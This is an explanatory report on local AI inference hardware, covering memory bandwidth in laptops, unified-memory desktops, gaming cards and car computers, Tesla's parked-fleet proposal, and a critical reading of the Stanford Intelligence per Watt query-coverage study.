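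NPU use may still grow. In October Microsoft announced "hybrid intelligence", a set of features that let its Copilot assistant run some tasks on the PC and send others to the cloud. The features require hardware that meets the Copilot+ standard, and Microsoft expects to release them over the following months. Windows Central considers the NPU too weak for most large language models, but memory would limit these laptops even if the NPU were faster.

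### Machines with 128 gigabytes or more

In an ordinary desktop, the graphics card has its own memory, separate from the CPU's main memory. Machines with unified memory have one pool for both, so the graphics processor can run a model that fills most of the computer's memory. Apple has built Macs this way since 2020. AMD followed with its Strix Halo chips, and NVIDIA with the GB10, which is used in its DGX Spark desktop and in near-identical machines from Dell, HP and others. In 2026 NVIDIA added RTX Spark, a related platform for Windows laptops and small desktops.

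These machines use the same kind of memory as phones, but more wires connect it to the processor. The GB10's LPDDR5X supplies 273 gigabytes a second, which at 8.5 gigabits a second per wire implies 256 wires, four times as many as in a phone. Apple's Max and Ultra chips have even more. The M4 Max supports 128 gigabytes of memory at 546 gigabytes a second. The newer M5 Ultra reaches 1.2 terabytes a second, a quarter of what an H200 gets from HBM.

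| Machine | Memory | Bandwidth | Price in October or November 2026 | Price per GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD Strix Halo (Ryzen AI Max+ 395) | 128 GB | 256 GB/s | from $3,500 | $27 |
| GMKtec EVO-X5 Pro (AMD PRO 495) | 192 GB | probably close to Strix Halo | $6,799 | $35 |
| NVIDIA RTX Spark | 128 GB | probably close to GB10 | from $6,000 | $47 |
| NVIDIA GB10 (DGX Spark, Dell, HP) | 128 GB | 273 GB/s | $5,749 to $7,901 | $45 to $62 |
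| Apple Mac Studio (M5 Ultra) | 256 GB, up to 512 GB | 1,200 GB/s | about $12,300 | $48 |

The prices are for whole computers, and they change quickly. At the start of October, HotHardware's *HP ZGX Nano G1n Review* (2026) listed HP's GB10 machine at $5,749. Dell's cost $5,903 that month and NVIDIA's own cost $6,950, according to TechRadar's *Dell put Nvidia DGX Spark silicon into its Pro Precision workstation*. Voltgrid News' *A 128 GB AI Box Costs $3,499.99 on Strix Halo* (2026) found that by November 28, the cheapest GB10 machine in stock at the makers' US stores cost $7,901. The Strix Halo and RTX Spark prices come from the same survey.

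AMD's newer chip mainly adds memory. Voltgrid News' *GMKtec EVO-X5 Pro* (2026) reports that in a test, the 192-gigabyte machine only matched a fast Strix Halo computer running llama.cpp. The whole system drew up to 198 watts, more than a hundred times the Galaxy phone's measured power.

### Measured speeds

The most useful comparison uses Qwen3.8 27B, a dense open-weight model, which reads all of its weights for every token. The reviewer StorageReview ran it on four machines in a 4-bit format that averages slightly under 5 bits per weight, which makes the model about 16 gigabytes. Voltgrid News' *Qwen3.8 27B Under $6,000* (2026) collected the results:

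| Machine | Memory type | One request (tokens/s) | Eight requests, total (tokens/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corsair V20C (Intel Arc Pro B70 card) | GDDR6, 608 GB/s | 19.8 | 35.4 |
| ASUS GR1X (RTX Spark) | LPDDR5X | 13.1 | 40.0 |
| MSI EdgeMesa N (RTX Spark) | LPDDR5X | 13.0 | 39.8 |
| Dell with GB10, 64 GB version | LPDDR5X, 273 GB/s | 11.0 | 35.3 |

For a single request, memory bandwidth limits the GB10 to about 17 tokens a second and the Intel card to about 37. The GB10 reached two thirds of its limit and the Intel card just over half, the same tendency that Chen found in data-center chips. With eight requests at once, the RTX Spark machines produced three times as much text in total as with one. Batching therefore also helps on a desktop shared by several people or AI agents, though each request then gets only 5 tokens a second. The machines ran different operating systems and software,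 so small differences between their results mean little.

Other reviewers got higher speeds from the same model. Tom's Guide's *I spent a week with Nvidia's RTX Spark mini PC* reports 26 to 31 tokens a second on an RTX Spark machine and 21 to 24 on a Strix Halo machine that cost $3,000 less. These speeds are too high for ordinary decoding, which reads the whole model for each token. Even at exactly 4 bits per weight, the model occupies 13.5 gigabytes, and reading it 24 times a second would take about 330 gigabytes a second, well over Strix Halo's 256. The machines probably used multi-token prediction, a form of speculative decoding built into Qwen3.8 27B. The RTX Spark machine also started answering in 0.3 to 1.0 seconds, compared with 1.1 to 2.4 for the Strix Halo machine, because its graphics processor processes prompts faster.

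Prompt-reading speed matters even more for AI agents, which repeatedly take in files, web pages and the results of their own actions. In *Going deep on local AI performance benchmarking with Apple’s Mac Studio*, Tom's Hardware replayed recorded agent sessions with Qwen3.8 27B on an M5 Ultra Mac Studio and a Dell GB10. The Mac finished in just under half the time and used about 16% less energy. It has more than four times the GB10's memory bandwidth, but most of the work in this test was prefill, the prompt-reading stage, which depends less on bandwidth.

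### Why a 120-billion-parameter model can be practical

At 4 bits per weight, a model with 120 billion parameters takes up 60 gigabytes. It fits in 128 gigabytes of memory with room for the key-value cache, the operating system and other programs. At 16 bits per weight, it would need 240 gigabytes and not fit. These figures apply to both dense and mixture-of-experts models.

The difference is in how much they read. Suppose the mixture-of-experts model uses 5 billion parameters per token, roughly the design of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b. On a GB10 the limits are:

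**dense: 273 GB/s ÷ 60 GB = 4.6 tokens per second**

**mixture of experts: 273 GB/s ÷ 2.5 GB = 109 tokens per second**

If the dense model reached two thirds of its limit, as Qwen3.8 27B did, it would generate 3 tokens a second and take 11 minutes to produce 2,000 tokens of reasoning. The mixture-of-experts model would probably fall further short of its limit because its work is split into smaller pieces, but even at half its limit it would produce the same 2,000 tokens in 37 seconds. The dense model would be tolerably fast only on a chip like the M5 Ultra, where its limit is 20 tokens a second.

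Long contexts shrink the advantage, because both designs also have to read the cache. With 5 gigabytes of cache, the mixture-of-experts model's limit drops from 109 tokens a second to 36, while the dense model's barely changes. A mixture-of-experts model's output is also usually worse than that of a dense model with the same total number of parameters, though better than that of one with the same number of active parameters.

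Microsoft has adapted one of its own models to run on this kind of machine. NDTV Profit's *Microsoft Takes AI Directly To PCs With New Coding Model* (2026) reports that MAI Code 1.1 Flash, which has 137 billion parameters in total, runs locally in about 53 gigabytes. The weights take up 51 of those gigabytes because Microsoft stores them at 3 bits each. GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's programming assistant, is set to choose between a local model and a cloud model for each task, starting with RTX Spark PCs.

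Microsoft also plans to support DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese model with 284 billion parameters, on RTX Spark. At 4 bits per weight, it would need 142 gigabytes of memory, more than these PCs have, so the local version will have to use about 3 bits per weight or keep some of the model in storage. A machine with 192 gigabytes could hold the 4-bit version, which is a reason to buy the extra memory even if it doesn't make smaller models faster.

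### Gaming cards and the lag behind the frontier

Gaming graphics cards use GDDR, a third kind of memory alongside HBM and LPDDR. Like LPDDR, it uses ordinary chips soldered to a circuit board, with no interposer, but each wire carries far more data. NVIDIA's RTX 5090 has 512 wires, each carrying 28 gigabits a second, for a total of about 1.8 terabytes a second. GDDR uses more power than LPDDR, and a card has room for only a limited number of chips around its processor. The 5090 has 32 gigabytes. The cheaper RTX 5070 has 12 gigabytes at 672 gigabytes a second. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia DGX Spark review* contrasts this with the Spark's 128 gigabytes at 273 gigabytes a second.

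A gaming card is therefore very fast as long as the model fits in its memory. The Tom's Guide reviewer also tried Qwen3.8 27B on a desktop with a 16-gigabyte RTX 5070 Ti. The card can generate over 60 tokens a second, but the speed fell to 4 or 5 when part of the model had to be stored in the computer's main memory.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in August 2025 that the best open models that fit on a single graphics card matched the most advanced models of 6 to 12 months earlier. It first calculated the largest model a card could hold, assuming 0.54 bytes per parameter (typical of 4-bit models), 6.6 gibibytes of cache for a context of about 8,000 tokens and 2 gibibytes for other software. The limits were about 28 billion parameters for the RTX 4090 and 40 billion for the RTX 5090, which then cost under $2,500.

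They then collected scores for the best open models within those limits and for the best models of any kind. For each benchmark, they fitted a straight line to each group's scores over time. The lag is the average horizontal distance between the two lines, or how many months later the small models reached a given score.

| Benchmark | What it measures | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | a composite of several tests | 6.3 months |
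| MMLU-Pro | academic knowledge and reasoning | 7.3 months |
| GPQA-Diamond | graduate-level science questions | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena | users' votes between two models' answers | 12.4 months |

The four results are not independent, since the composite index includes both MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond. Epoch AI also warns that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. The LM Arena result fits that warning because it relies on users' votes rather than a fixed set of questions with known answers, although developers can tune for votes too. Small models were also improving faster than frontier models on LM Arena, by 125 points a year compared with 80.

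The study's method may overestimate the size of the reasoning models that gaming cards can run. These models can write 20,000 tokens per answer, which would raise the cache to 15 gibibytes and reduce the 5090's limit from 40 billion parameters to about 25 billion. The study also counted only models that fit entirely in the card's memory, which favors dense models and leaves out the large mixture-of-experts models that run well with 128 gigabytes of unified memory. Owners of machines with that much memory may therefore be closer to the frontier than the study suggests, though they get answers more slowly than they would from a gaming card.

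Epoch AI's later estimates cover open-weight models of any size, including many far too large for a gaming card. In May 2026, it found that the best open-weight models had trailed the leading models by an average of four months since January on its index of general capability. The gap in scores was about the same as that between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also reports lags of about seven months in a test of furniture assembly from photos (September 2026) and six to seven months in cybersecurity (October 2026).

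Epoch has not repeated the gaming-card study. Models that fit on one card are a small subset of open-weight models, so they presumably trail by at least as much as the best open models of any size do. A lag of 6 to 12 months is still plausible for late 2026, but the evidence for it is over a year old.

### How many people run models locally

There appears to be no reliable public count of people who run language models on their own computers. AI PC sales do not provide one, because many buyers get the NPU as part of an ordinary laptop and may never use it. Gaming cards are much more common than 128-gigabyte machines, but most people buy them for games.

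Demand for the largest machines exceeds supply. Tom's Hardware reports a wait of 13 to 15 weeks for a Mac Studio with the M5 Ultra, and ASUS's $5,999 GB10 machine had sold out in Voltgrid News's November price survey. But memory is scarce, so long waits may reflect low production as much as a large number of buyers. Because a machine with 128 gigabytes costs $3,500 or more, people who run the larger open models at home or at work are probably a small minority of PC users.

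## Driving computers and the proposal to use parked cars

A self-driving car has to run its AI models continuously while it is moving, and its battery stores roughly a thousand times as much energy as a laptop's. Driving computers are therefore among the most powerful AI devices that ordinary people own. They use LPDDR and GDDR, the same kinds of memory found in laptops and gaming cards. Most cars are parked for most of the day, so Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has proposed using their computers to run AI models for other people.

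### Why the models run in the car

A request to a distant server over a mobile network might take about a tenth of a second, during which a car at 108 kilometers an hour travels 3 meters. The worst delay matters more than the average one because the car may have to brake at any moment, even in a tunnel with no signal. IDTechEx's *Why Consumer Electronics Will Continue to Lead the Edge AI Chip Market* (2026) calls low latency and constant performance vital for such maneuvers.

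The cameras also produce too much data to send. Eight 5-megapixel cameras at 30 frames a second generate 1.2 billion pixels a second, or nearly 10 gigabits a second at one byte per pixel. Compression would shrink the stream enough for a good mobile connection, but it takes time and discards detail.

Driving also has tighter deadlines than chat. A chatbot's user hardly notices an extra half second, but a car processing 30 frames a second has 33 milliseconds for each, and a late decision may be useless. The images arrive continuously. The car's computer also serves only one "user", so it can't wait for other users' requests and process them together as a server does.

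Networks that interpret images apply each weight to many parts of the picture, so their work is more like prefill than decode. Memory can still limit them, because they write large intermediate results to memory and read them back. *Memory Bandwidth, Not FLOPs* (2026) tested a decoder that outlines the objects in an image and a version of it that handles fewer intermediate values. The reduced version was 1.5 to 2.1 times as fast as the original on NVIDIA's AGX Orin board, which has 204.8 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth, and 2.4 to 4.7 times as fast on the Orin Nano, which has 68 gigabytes a second.

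Newer driving systems add a model that chooses the car's actions. Tesla's model has 3 billion parameters, according to *Musk says Tesla cars will not receive AI5 chips*, UA.News' summary of reporting by the news site Electrek. If each parameter takes one byte and the chip reads them all once per frame, this model alone needs 90 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth at 30 frames a second.

### The chips and their memory

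Many carmakers buy their driving computers from NVIDIA, whose current driving chip is Drive Thor. NVIDIA also sells Thor as a module for robots, which draws 40 to 130 watts and has 128 gigabytes of LPDDR5X at 273 gigabytes a second, the same bandwidth as NVIDIA's GB10 desktops. The module performs about 1,035 trillion dense 4-bit operations a second, which puts it near the thresholds in the US export rules. It can perform almost 3,800 of these operations in the time it takes to read one byte from memory, but decoding with 4-bit weights needs only four per byte. NVIDIA reports its automotive revenue but not the number of Thor chips it ships.

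Some Chinese carmakers design their own chips. NIO's NX9031 uses LPDDR5X. XPeng puts up to three of its Turing chips in a car and says they can run models with up to 30 billion parameters, which would take 15 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter. Each Turing chip is usually rated at about 750 TOPS, but the number format isn't given, so the rating is hard to compare with NVIDIA's. XPeng sold about 430,000 cars in 2025, not all of them with Turing chips. *XPeng shops its self-driving tech to automakers* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the company is now offering its driving technology to other carmakers after a deal with Volkswagen.

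Tesla has far more cars on the road. By October 2026 it had delivered over 10 million, including 486,532 in the third quarter, according to *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* (苏, 2026). Many have an older computer called Hardware 3. Tesla introduced its successor, AI4, in 2023, so probably around 5 million cars have AI4.

An AI4 computer contains two identical chips, each with 16 gigabytes of GDDR6. Tesla does not appear to have published their bandwidth. Sixteen gigabytes of GDDR6 normally takes eight memory chips with 32 wires each, which at 12 to 14 gigabits a second per wire would supply 380 to 450 gigabytes a second. DonanımHaber's *Tesla, araçları ve insansı robotları için geliştirdiği AI5 çipini tanıttı* reports that the next chip, AI5, has five times AI4's bandwidth, and Kiến Thức's *Elon Musk khoe Chip AI Tesla AI5 nhanh gấp 40 lần* cites an estimate of 768 to 1,536 gigabytes a second for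 AI5. Together, these figures would imply a lower bandwidth for AI4, about 150 to 310 gigabytes a second.

The AI5 estimate assumes that the 12 memory packages visible in a photo of the chip are GDDR. This is doubtful because DonanımHaber also reports that Tesla plans up to 144 gigabytes of memory, or 12 gigabytes per package. GDDR chips hold 2 or 3 gigabytes each, while 12 gigabytes is a common size for LPDDR5X packages. If the photo shows the full memory, AI5 probably uses LPDDR.

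| Chip | Memory | Bandwidth | Arithmetic rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Thor, robot module | 128 GB LPDDR5X | 273 GB/s | 1,035 trillion 4-bit operations/s, dense |
| Tesla AI4, each of two chips | 16 GB GDDR6 | roughly 150 to 450 GB/s | unclear |
| Tesla AI5 | up to 144 GB, probably LPDDR5X | about 5 times AI4 | 8 to 10 times AI4 |

Musk has claimed much larger gains for AI5, including a 40-fold increase in performance. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk claims Tesla's new AI5 chip is 40x more performant* points out that this figure applies only to certain tasks and that the basis of comparison is unclear. TechRadar's *Elon Musk avduker Teslas kraftige nye AI5-brikke* reports a more modest claim, that one AI5 has five times the usable computing power of two AI4 chips. That is ten times the power of one AI4 chip, which matches the increase in raw computing power Tesla is aiming for.

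Tesla's attempt to improve AI4 shows how much bandwidth matters in a car. AI4.5 was to have 32 gigabytes of LPDDR5X per chip, but in November 2026 Musk said Tesla had reduced this to 24 gigabytes because memory was expensive and bandwidth was limited. Reading 32 gigabytes for every frame, at 30 frames a second, would take 960 gigabytes a second. A driving computer doesn't need to read all of its memory for each frame, but data it can't read in time does little to improve a decision. In December, Reuters' *Tesla scraps AI4.5 chip over memory bandwidth issues, The Information reports* said Tesla had canceled the chip. According to UA.News' *Tesla reportedly cancels AI4.5 car chip development*, the board could not supply enough bandwidth after the change of memory type.

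### How much bandwidth a single stream uses

The NVIDIA processor timings given earlier come from Chen's May 2026 paper on "physical AI", a term for robots, vehicles and similar machines that work on a single stream. Chen tested four rented cloud processors rather than car or robot computers, though two of the four, the L4 and L40S, use GDDR6, as AI4 does. The models were similar in size to OpenVLA, an open model that controls robot arms.

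Launch delay is one of several reasons the processors fell short of their nominal bandwidth, since each token requires around 280 launches. On the H100, reading the weights and cache should take 4.6 milliseconds per token, but each token took 14.8 milliseconds, and removing the launch delay saved only 3.1. The remaining gap of about 7 milliseconds has other causes, so the experiment does not fully support Chen's conclusion that launches are the main constraint on the H100.

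Long contexts also widen the gap between actual and maximum speed. With Mistral 7B, the L4 reached 74% of its maximum speed at 2,048 tokens but only 35% at 16,384. The maximum already accounts for the time needed to read the larger cache. Chen suggests that, on a small processor, the calculations that use the cache also start to take significant time. A driving model that keeps a long history of video could have the same problem.

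The third reason is software that handles compressed weights badly. A robot running OpenVLA has to generate seven tokens for each movement. With 16-bit weights, the L4 takes 62 milliseconds per token, or 0.44 seconds for all seven, and a car on a highway would travel 13 meters in that time. With the best 4-bit software, the seven tokens take 0.12 seconds, and the car would travel under 4 meters. Chen emphasizes that the H100, with eleven times the bandwidth, was then only about 1.5 times as fast as the L4, but this comparison favors the L4 because the H100 was still running the 16-bit model.

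Compression also saved less time than expected on NVIDIA's Jetson Orin NX, a board for robots with about 102 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth. *BitNest* (2026) tested a version of Llama 2 7B on it. At 16 bits, the model generated 6.0 tokens a second, roughly 80% of the maximum the bandwidth allows. Halving the size of the weights to 8 bits should have nearly doubled the speed, but it rose only to 7.8 tokens a second. BitNest's method, a form of speculative decoding that drafts with a low-bit version of the same weights, reached about 9 tokens a second.

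### Musk's proposal

Musk described the parked-car idea on Tesla's earnings call of April 23, 2024. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Car Computers Could Be Monetized In Other Ways* (2024) called it the first time its writer had heard Musk's team discuss the topic, in answer to a question about "distributed inference". Hawkins, a transportation journalist, quotes the arithmetic, which assumes a future fleet of 100 million Teslas with about a kilowatt of inference computing each:

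**100 million cars × 1 kilowatt = 100 gigawatts**

Musk repeated the figures on the October 22, 2025 call, this time suggesting that the cars might be "bored", Tom's Hardware reported. EVXL's *Tesla’s Parked Fleet as Global AI Network* (2025) links the revived proposal to AI5, which Musk thought might be more powerful than driving requires, and notes that the average car is parked 95% of the time.

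An advantage of the proposal is that a car already has a power supply and a cooling system, and its owner has paid for the chip, while new data centers can wait years for permits and grid connections. The cars would still need electricity, though, and a hundred gigawatts is about a fifth of average US electricity demand.

The number of cars is the weakest part of the calculation. At its third-quarter rate, Tesla delivers about 1.9 million cars a year, so it would need another 46 years to reach 100 million even if nobody scrapped one. At 3 million a year, which Musk has called possible within about two years, it would still need 30 years.

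A kilowatt per car is also an assumption about future hardware. Even if it proves right, it measures only the electricity used. How much text the cars could generate depends on their memory and on how many requests each can serve at once.

### What a parked car could run

A parked car could serve many users at once. A dispatcher could send it their requests, and the chip could batch them as a server does, within the limits of its memory. Llama 3 8B at 4 bits needs 4 gigabytes for weights and 0.54 gigabytes for each user's 4,096-token cache. An AI4 chip could hold the model and 16 users' caches in 12.6 gigabytes, leaving 3.4 for other software. Assuming 300 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth, it could generate at most 380 tokens a second in total, or 24 per user, compared with at most 66 if it served only one user.

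Two such chips could generate about 760 tokens a second, so matching an H200 serving 64 users would take about ten cars. A large fleet could therefore do a useful amount of work with small models.

A 27-billion-parameter model would nearly fill the memory of an AI4 chip or a 16-gigabyte laptop, leaving hardly any room for users' caches. The most capable models don't fit at all. According to VectorShift's summary of the October 2025 call, Musk said that Grok, the chatbot model from his company xAI, is too large for a car, and that Tesla's own models are 5 to 10% of Grok's size.

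A large model split among cars would run slowly because of network delays. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 500 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter. If each AI4 car could spare 25 of its 32 gigabytes, the model would need 20 cars, and every token would have to pass through all of them in order. If each transfer over home internet connections took 20 milliseconds, one token would take at least 0.4 seconds, and 2,000 tokens of reasoning would take over 13 minutes. The cars could work on other users' requests at the same time, which might make the total output respectable but wouldn't shorten each user's wait. The chain would also break whenever someone drove one of the cars away.

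When the whole model fits in one car, an ordinary connection is fast enough, since prompts and answers are small. Strangers' prompts, and any model weights the developer wants to keep secret, are harder to protect, because they would pass through a computer in somebody else's garage, where the owner has physical access to the hardware.

### Batteries and owners

Drawing one kilowatt for ten hours a night uses 10 kilowatt-hours, enough to drive a Tesla about 40 miles. Over a year that is 3,650 kilowatt-hours, more than the car would use to drive 12,000 miles. Taking that energy from the battery would more than double the battery's use and wear. A plugged-in car could take the power from the wall and barely use its battery, so the proposal is largely limited to cars that charge overnight at home or at work.

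The owner would also pay for the electricity, about $600 a year at typical US household prices. The driving computer might age faster. It now runs mainly while the car is moving, about 5% of the time, so using every idle hour would increase its running time 20-fold. The computer is safety equipment, and its failure could be expensive.

Few owners would accept these costs without payment. Particle.news' *Musk Pitches Tesla Fleet as Distributed AI Network* notes that owners might opt in for compensation but that Tesla had announced no terms. Owners may also soon be able to earn more by using their idle cars as robotaxis. Tesla expects to let the first owners do this from about the second quarter of 2027, according to cash.ch's *Musk schwärmt nach Tesla-Gewinneinbruch von Robotern*.

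### What Tesla has done

By early December 2026, Tesla did not appear to have launched a service or a pilot that runs other people's AI requests on customers' cars. *Elon Musk a distribuovaná AI*, a post on the personal blog Radkův poznámkový blok, had found neither in February. The closest thing since then is Digital Optimus, a joint project with xAI to automate office work. In March Musk said it works in every car with AI4, so that "your car can do office work for you when not driving", according to Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Says 'Digital Optimus' Works On All Tesla Cars*. Using a car for its owner's own work avoids much of the consent and privacy problem, but there is no sign that owners have received the feature.

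In the same post, Musk said Tesla was deploying millions of dedicated Digital Optimus units at its Supercharger stations, where it has about 7 gigawatts of power available. Dedicated units would stay in place and would not need an owner's permission. In June, Tesla applied to register the name Megapod for modular data-center hardware. *Tesla registra il marchio Megapod per vendere data center AI* (2026) notes that Tesla declared only an intention to use the name and had not presented a product.

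Tesla's chip plans have also moved away from the proposal. On November 22, Musk said that AI5 would go to Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot, and that cars would stay on AI4. AI5's larger memory would have made parked cars much more useful for inference. Teslarati's *Tesla eyes AI5 chip as exclusive Optimus trait, not needed for self-driving* adds that Tesla also plans to train AI models on AI5 and aims for volume production in 2027. After canceling AI4.5, Tesla is reconsidering whether to adapt AI5 or its successor for cars, but Reuters reports that both chips currently use enough power to reduce driving range.

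## The Stanford test of how many queries a local model can answer

A device may have enough speed and memory to run a model that still isn't good enough for what people ask. The largest test of this is *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025), a study from Stanford University and Together AI, a cloud company. The researchers gave about a million queries to more than 20 models that can run on personal hardware and measured query coverage, the share of queries answered acceptably. They posted the study in November 2025 and have since revised it.

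In the Stanford test, local models answered 88.7% of the queries, counting every query that at least one model got right. The best single model answered 71.3%, and a small model running on a phone answered 38%.

### Queries, models and grading

The researchers took 500,000 queries from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT prompts, and 500,000 from NaturalReasoning, a set of questions in subjects such as mathematics and physics. They added 12,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro and 26,500 from SuperGPQA, which covers 285 graduate-level disciplines. They removed duplicates, unintelligible queries, non-English chat prompts and anything over 32,000 characters. Each query was a single prompt with a single answer, so the main test included no follow-up questions, long documents or use of other software.

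A model counted as local if it had at most 20 billion active parameters. The local models came mainly from four open-weight families: Qwen3, Gemma 3, IBM's Granite 4.0 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Because the limit applies only to active parameters, gpt-oss-120b qualifies as local with about 120 billion parameters in total. It also meets the study's definition of a frontier model, at least 100 billion parameters.

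Most of the study's eight accelerators were data-center chips. The main local machine was a Mac Studio with an M4 Max chip and 128 gigabytes of memory, and an appendix adds an iPhone 16 Pro.

Grading depended on the dataset. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers checked whether the model chose the right option. For NaturalReasoning, another language model compared the answer with a reference answer. Chat prompts usually have no single right answer, so a language model compared the local model's reply with one from Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, and a win or a tie counted as success. It judged replies to technical prompts only on correctness, and replies to open-ended prompts also on qualities such as helpfulness and creativity.

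### Coverage by model and device

| Model | Weights at 4 bits | Queries answered |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 20+ models for each query, chosen with hindsight | 60 GB for the largest alone | 88.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 60 GB | 71.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 16 GB | 69.5% |
| Qwen3 14B | 7 GB | 59.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 4 GB | 57.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 2 GB | 49.3% |
| Qwen3 4B at 4 bits on an iPhone 16 Pro | 2 GB | 38.0% |

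The 71.3% therefore applies to machines like the 128-gigabyte computers that cost $3,500 or more in late 2026. An ordinary laptop with 16 gigabytes could hold Qwen3 14B, which answered about 60%. Its score on the laptop would be a little lower, because the Qwen3 results above the last row probably come from 16-bit weights, and Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that each halving of precision lowered the score by about 2.5 percentage points.

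Compression explains part of the phone's low score. At 4 bits, Qwen3 4B scored 44.5% on the M4 Max, about five points below its score in the main comparison. On the iPhone it scored another 6.5 points lower, which the researchers attribute to the 4-bit integer format in Apple's software and to the phone's limited memory. The phone test used only a subset of the queries, so these differences are approximate. Gemma 3 4B and a small Granite model scored lower still on the phone, at 32.0% and 28.5%. All three models are older than those Apple and Google introduced in 2026, so a current phone would probably do better.

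The phone was also slow, taking 37 seconds per query compared with 3.5 on the M4 Max. It drew 9.5 watts, so each query used about 350 joules, or 0.7% of the phone's battery, and 100 queries would use most of a charge. The paper's reported phone result of 42.5% for the 16-bit version of Qwen3 4B is hard to explain, because 4 billion weights at 2 bytes each would fill all 8 gigabytes of the phone's memory.

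### Chat and technical questions

Local models did much better on chat than on technical questions. The best single model answered 88.9% of the chat prompts, 80.4% of MMLU-Pro, 64.9% of NaturalReasoning and 51.5% of SuperGPQA. Nearly half of the chat prompts were about arts, entertainment and media, and 18% were about computing and mathematics. Even with the best model chosen for each query, local models answered only 60% of queries in architecture and engineering, compared with over 93% in creative fields.

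The overall score depends on how much weight each dataset gets. The four scores above average 71.4%, almost exactly the study's overall figure for its best model, so the researchers seem to have weighted the datasets equally. That would make 26,500 graduate-level questions count as much as 500,000 chat prompts. Weighting by number of queries would raise the score to about 76%.

The researchers chose the mix of queries, so neither figure is a share of real traffic. They cite an OpenAI study in which 77% of ChatGPT queries involved practical guidance, information seeking or writing. For someone who uses a chatbot mostly in those ways, coverage might be closer to the 88.9% for chat, while for an engineer it might be much lower.

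The paper is inconsistent about how many of the reasoning questions at least one local model can answer. The main text says over four fifths, but a table in the appendix lists 63.0% for NaturalReasoning and 98.4% for chat. The 63.0% can't describe the full pool of models, since the best one alone answered 64.9%. It may describe the four smaller models in the routing simulation, whose combined coverage the paper gives as 80.7%, exactly the average of 98.4% and 63.0%. If so, leaving out gpt-oss-120b and the other models lowers the headline figure by eight points, even if every query goes to the best of the four.

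### What hindsight adds

To get 88.7% in practice, a user would have to know in advance which of more than 20 models would answer each query correctly. The researchers knew this only because they had run every model and graded the answers.

Choosing the best of many answers also counts lucky guesses as successes. Questions in MMLU-Pro have up to ten options. If 20 models each picked one of ten at random, at least one would be right 88% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰), even though each model alone would score 10%. Real models know many of the answers and tend to make the same mistakes, so luck contributes much less than this, but it must account for some of the local pool's 93.4% on MMLU-Pro. *The Capability Frontier* (2026) makes a related objection to earlier estimates of this kind, which is that picking whatever scored highest in a noisy sample overstates how well it will do next time. This bias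 is known in economics as the optimizer's curse.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues accept part of this objection. Their pool of over 20 local models beat their pool of three cloud models on the reasoning benchmarks, and they call this a selection effect of the difference in pool size. They also describe perfect routing as a theoretical upper bound, but their abstract states without that qualification that local models can answer 88.7% of the queries. The two lead researchers, Saad-Falcon and Narayan (2026), are more precise in a later retrospective, *From Minions to OpenJarvis*, where they write that "some local LM" can answer that share.

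A router is software that decides which model gets a query, and existing routers achieve only a small part of the gain that perfect choices would give. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) compared 10 routing methods on 33 models and 21 datasets, and found that several recent methods, including commercial ones, did not reliably beat a simple baseline. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) lists the benchmark's average scores: 68.0 for the best single model, 71.9 for the best router and 91.6 for a perfect choice made with hindsight. The best router closed about a sixth of the gap between the best single model and the perfect choice. The same improvement in the Stanford study would raise coverage from 71.3% to about 74%, but this is a rough estimate because the two studies used different models and questions.

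Better training of the routers has not helped much either. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) tested 21 methods and found that most reached about the same accuracy, far below what a perfect choice of model would achieve. More training data, larger text encoders and further tuning added only 1.24 percentage points on average. The routers had learned which models are generally strong, but they could not predict which would succeed on a particular hard query, which is difficult to judge from the question alone.

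### The judge and the comparison models

The chat results, which are the most favorable to local models, depend on another model's judgment. That judge was GPT-4o according to one of the paper's appendices and Qwen3-235B according to another. If it was Qwen3-235B, it compared every answer with its own. It might then have favored its own answers, which would make local coverage look too low, or favored the smaller Qwen3 models for writing in a similar style, which would make their coverage look too high. Saad-Falcon and colleagues list the judge's possible biases among the study's limitations but do not estimate their size.

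On the chat test, gpt-oss-120b scored 89.2% and GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship at the time, scored 81.9%, which suggests that the test can't separate strong models. GPT-5 was almost certainly more capable, so the difference probably reflects the judge's preferences or prompts too easy to require a better model. A success on chat is best read as an answer about as acceptable as a large open-weight model's, though the best cloud model might have done better.

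The comparison is also dated, because it used local and cloud models that were current in October 2025, and both kinds have improved greatly since then. Saad-Falcon and Narayan estimate that open-weight models trail the best cloud models by 6 to 12 months on most personal tasks, the same range that Epoch AI found for gaming cards. The group released its testing software so that others can repeat the measurements, but the May 2026 retrospective still relies on the 88.7% figure from 2025.

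### Progress since 2023

Coverage by the best local model tested for each year rose from 23.2% in 2023 (Mixtral 8×7B) to 48.7% in 2024 (Llama 3.1 8B) and 71.3% in 2025 (gpt-oss-120b).

Part of the last increase comes from using a model that needs about 15 times as much memory. Qwen3 8B, the same size as the 2024 model, scored 57.5%, so a user with the same memory gained about nine points in a year instead of 23. Qwen3 4B even slightly beat Llama 3.1 8B with half as many weights.

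The 2023 starting point may be too low. The paper lists Mixtral under the name of its base version, which was not trained to follow instructions, while the Llama model is an instruction-trained version. If the researchers used the base version of Mixtral, a better choice was available in 2023. The older models also had to match chat answers from Qwen3-235B, a 2025 model. The rise therefore measures how quickly local models approached a fixed standard, while frontier models continued to improve.

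### Energy and batching

The study is named after its measure of efficiency, which is a model's accuracy divided by the average power the chip draws while answering. By this measure, local inference improved 5.3-fold between 2023 and 2025. The researchers attribute a factor of 3.1 to better models and 1.7 to better hardware. In an earlier version of the paper, the hardware factor came from comparing two generations of NVIDIA's data-center chips, so it is weak evidence of how much personal devices improved.

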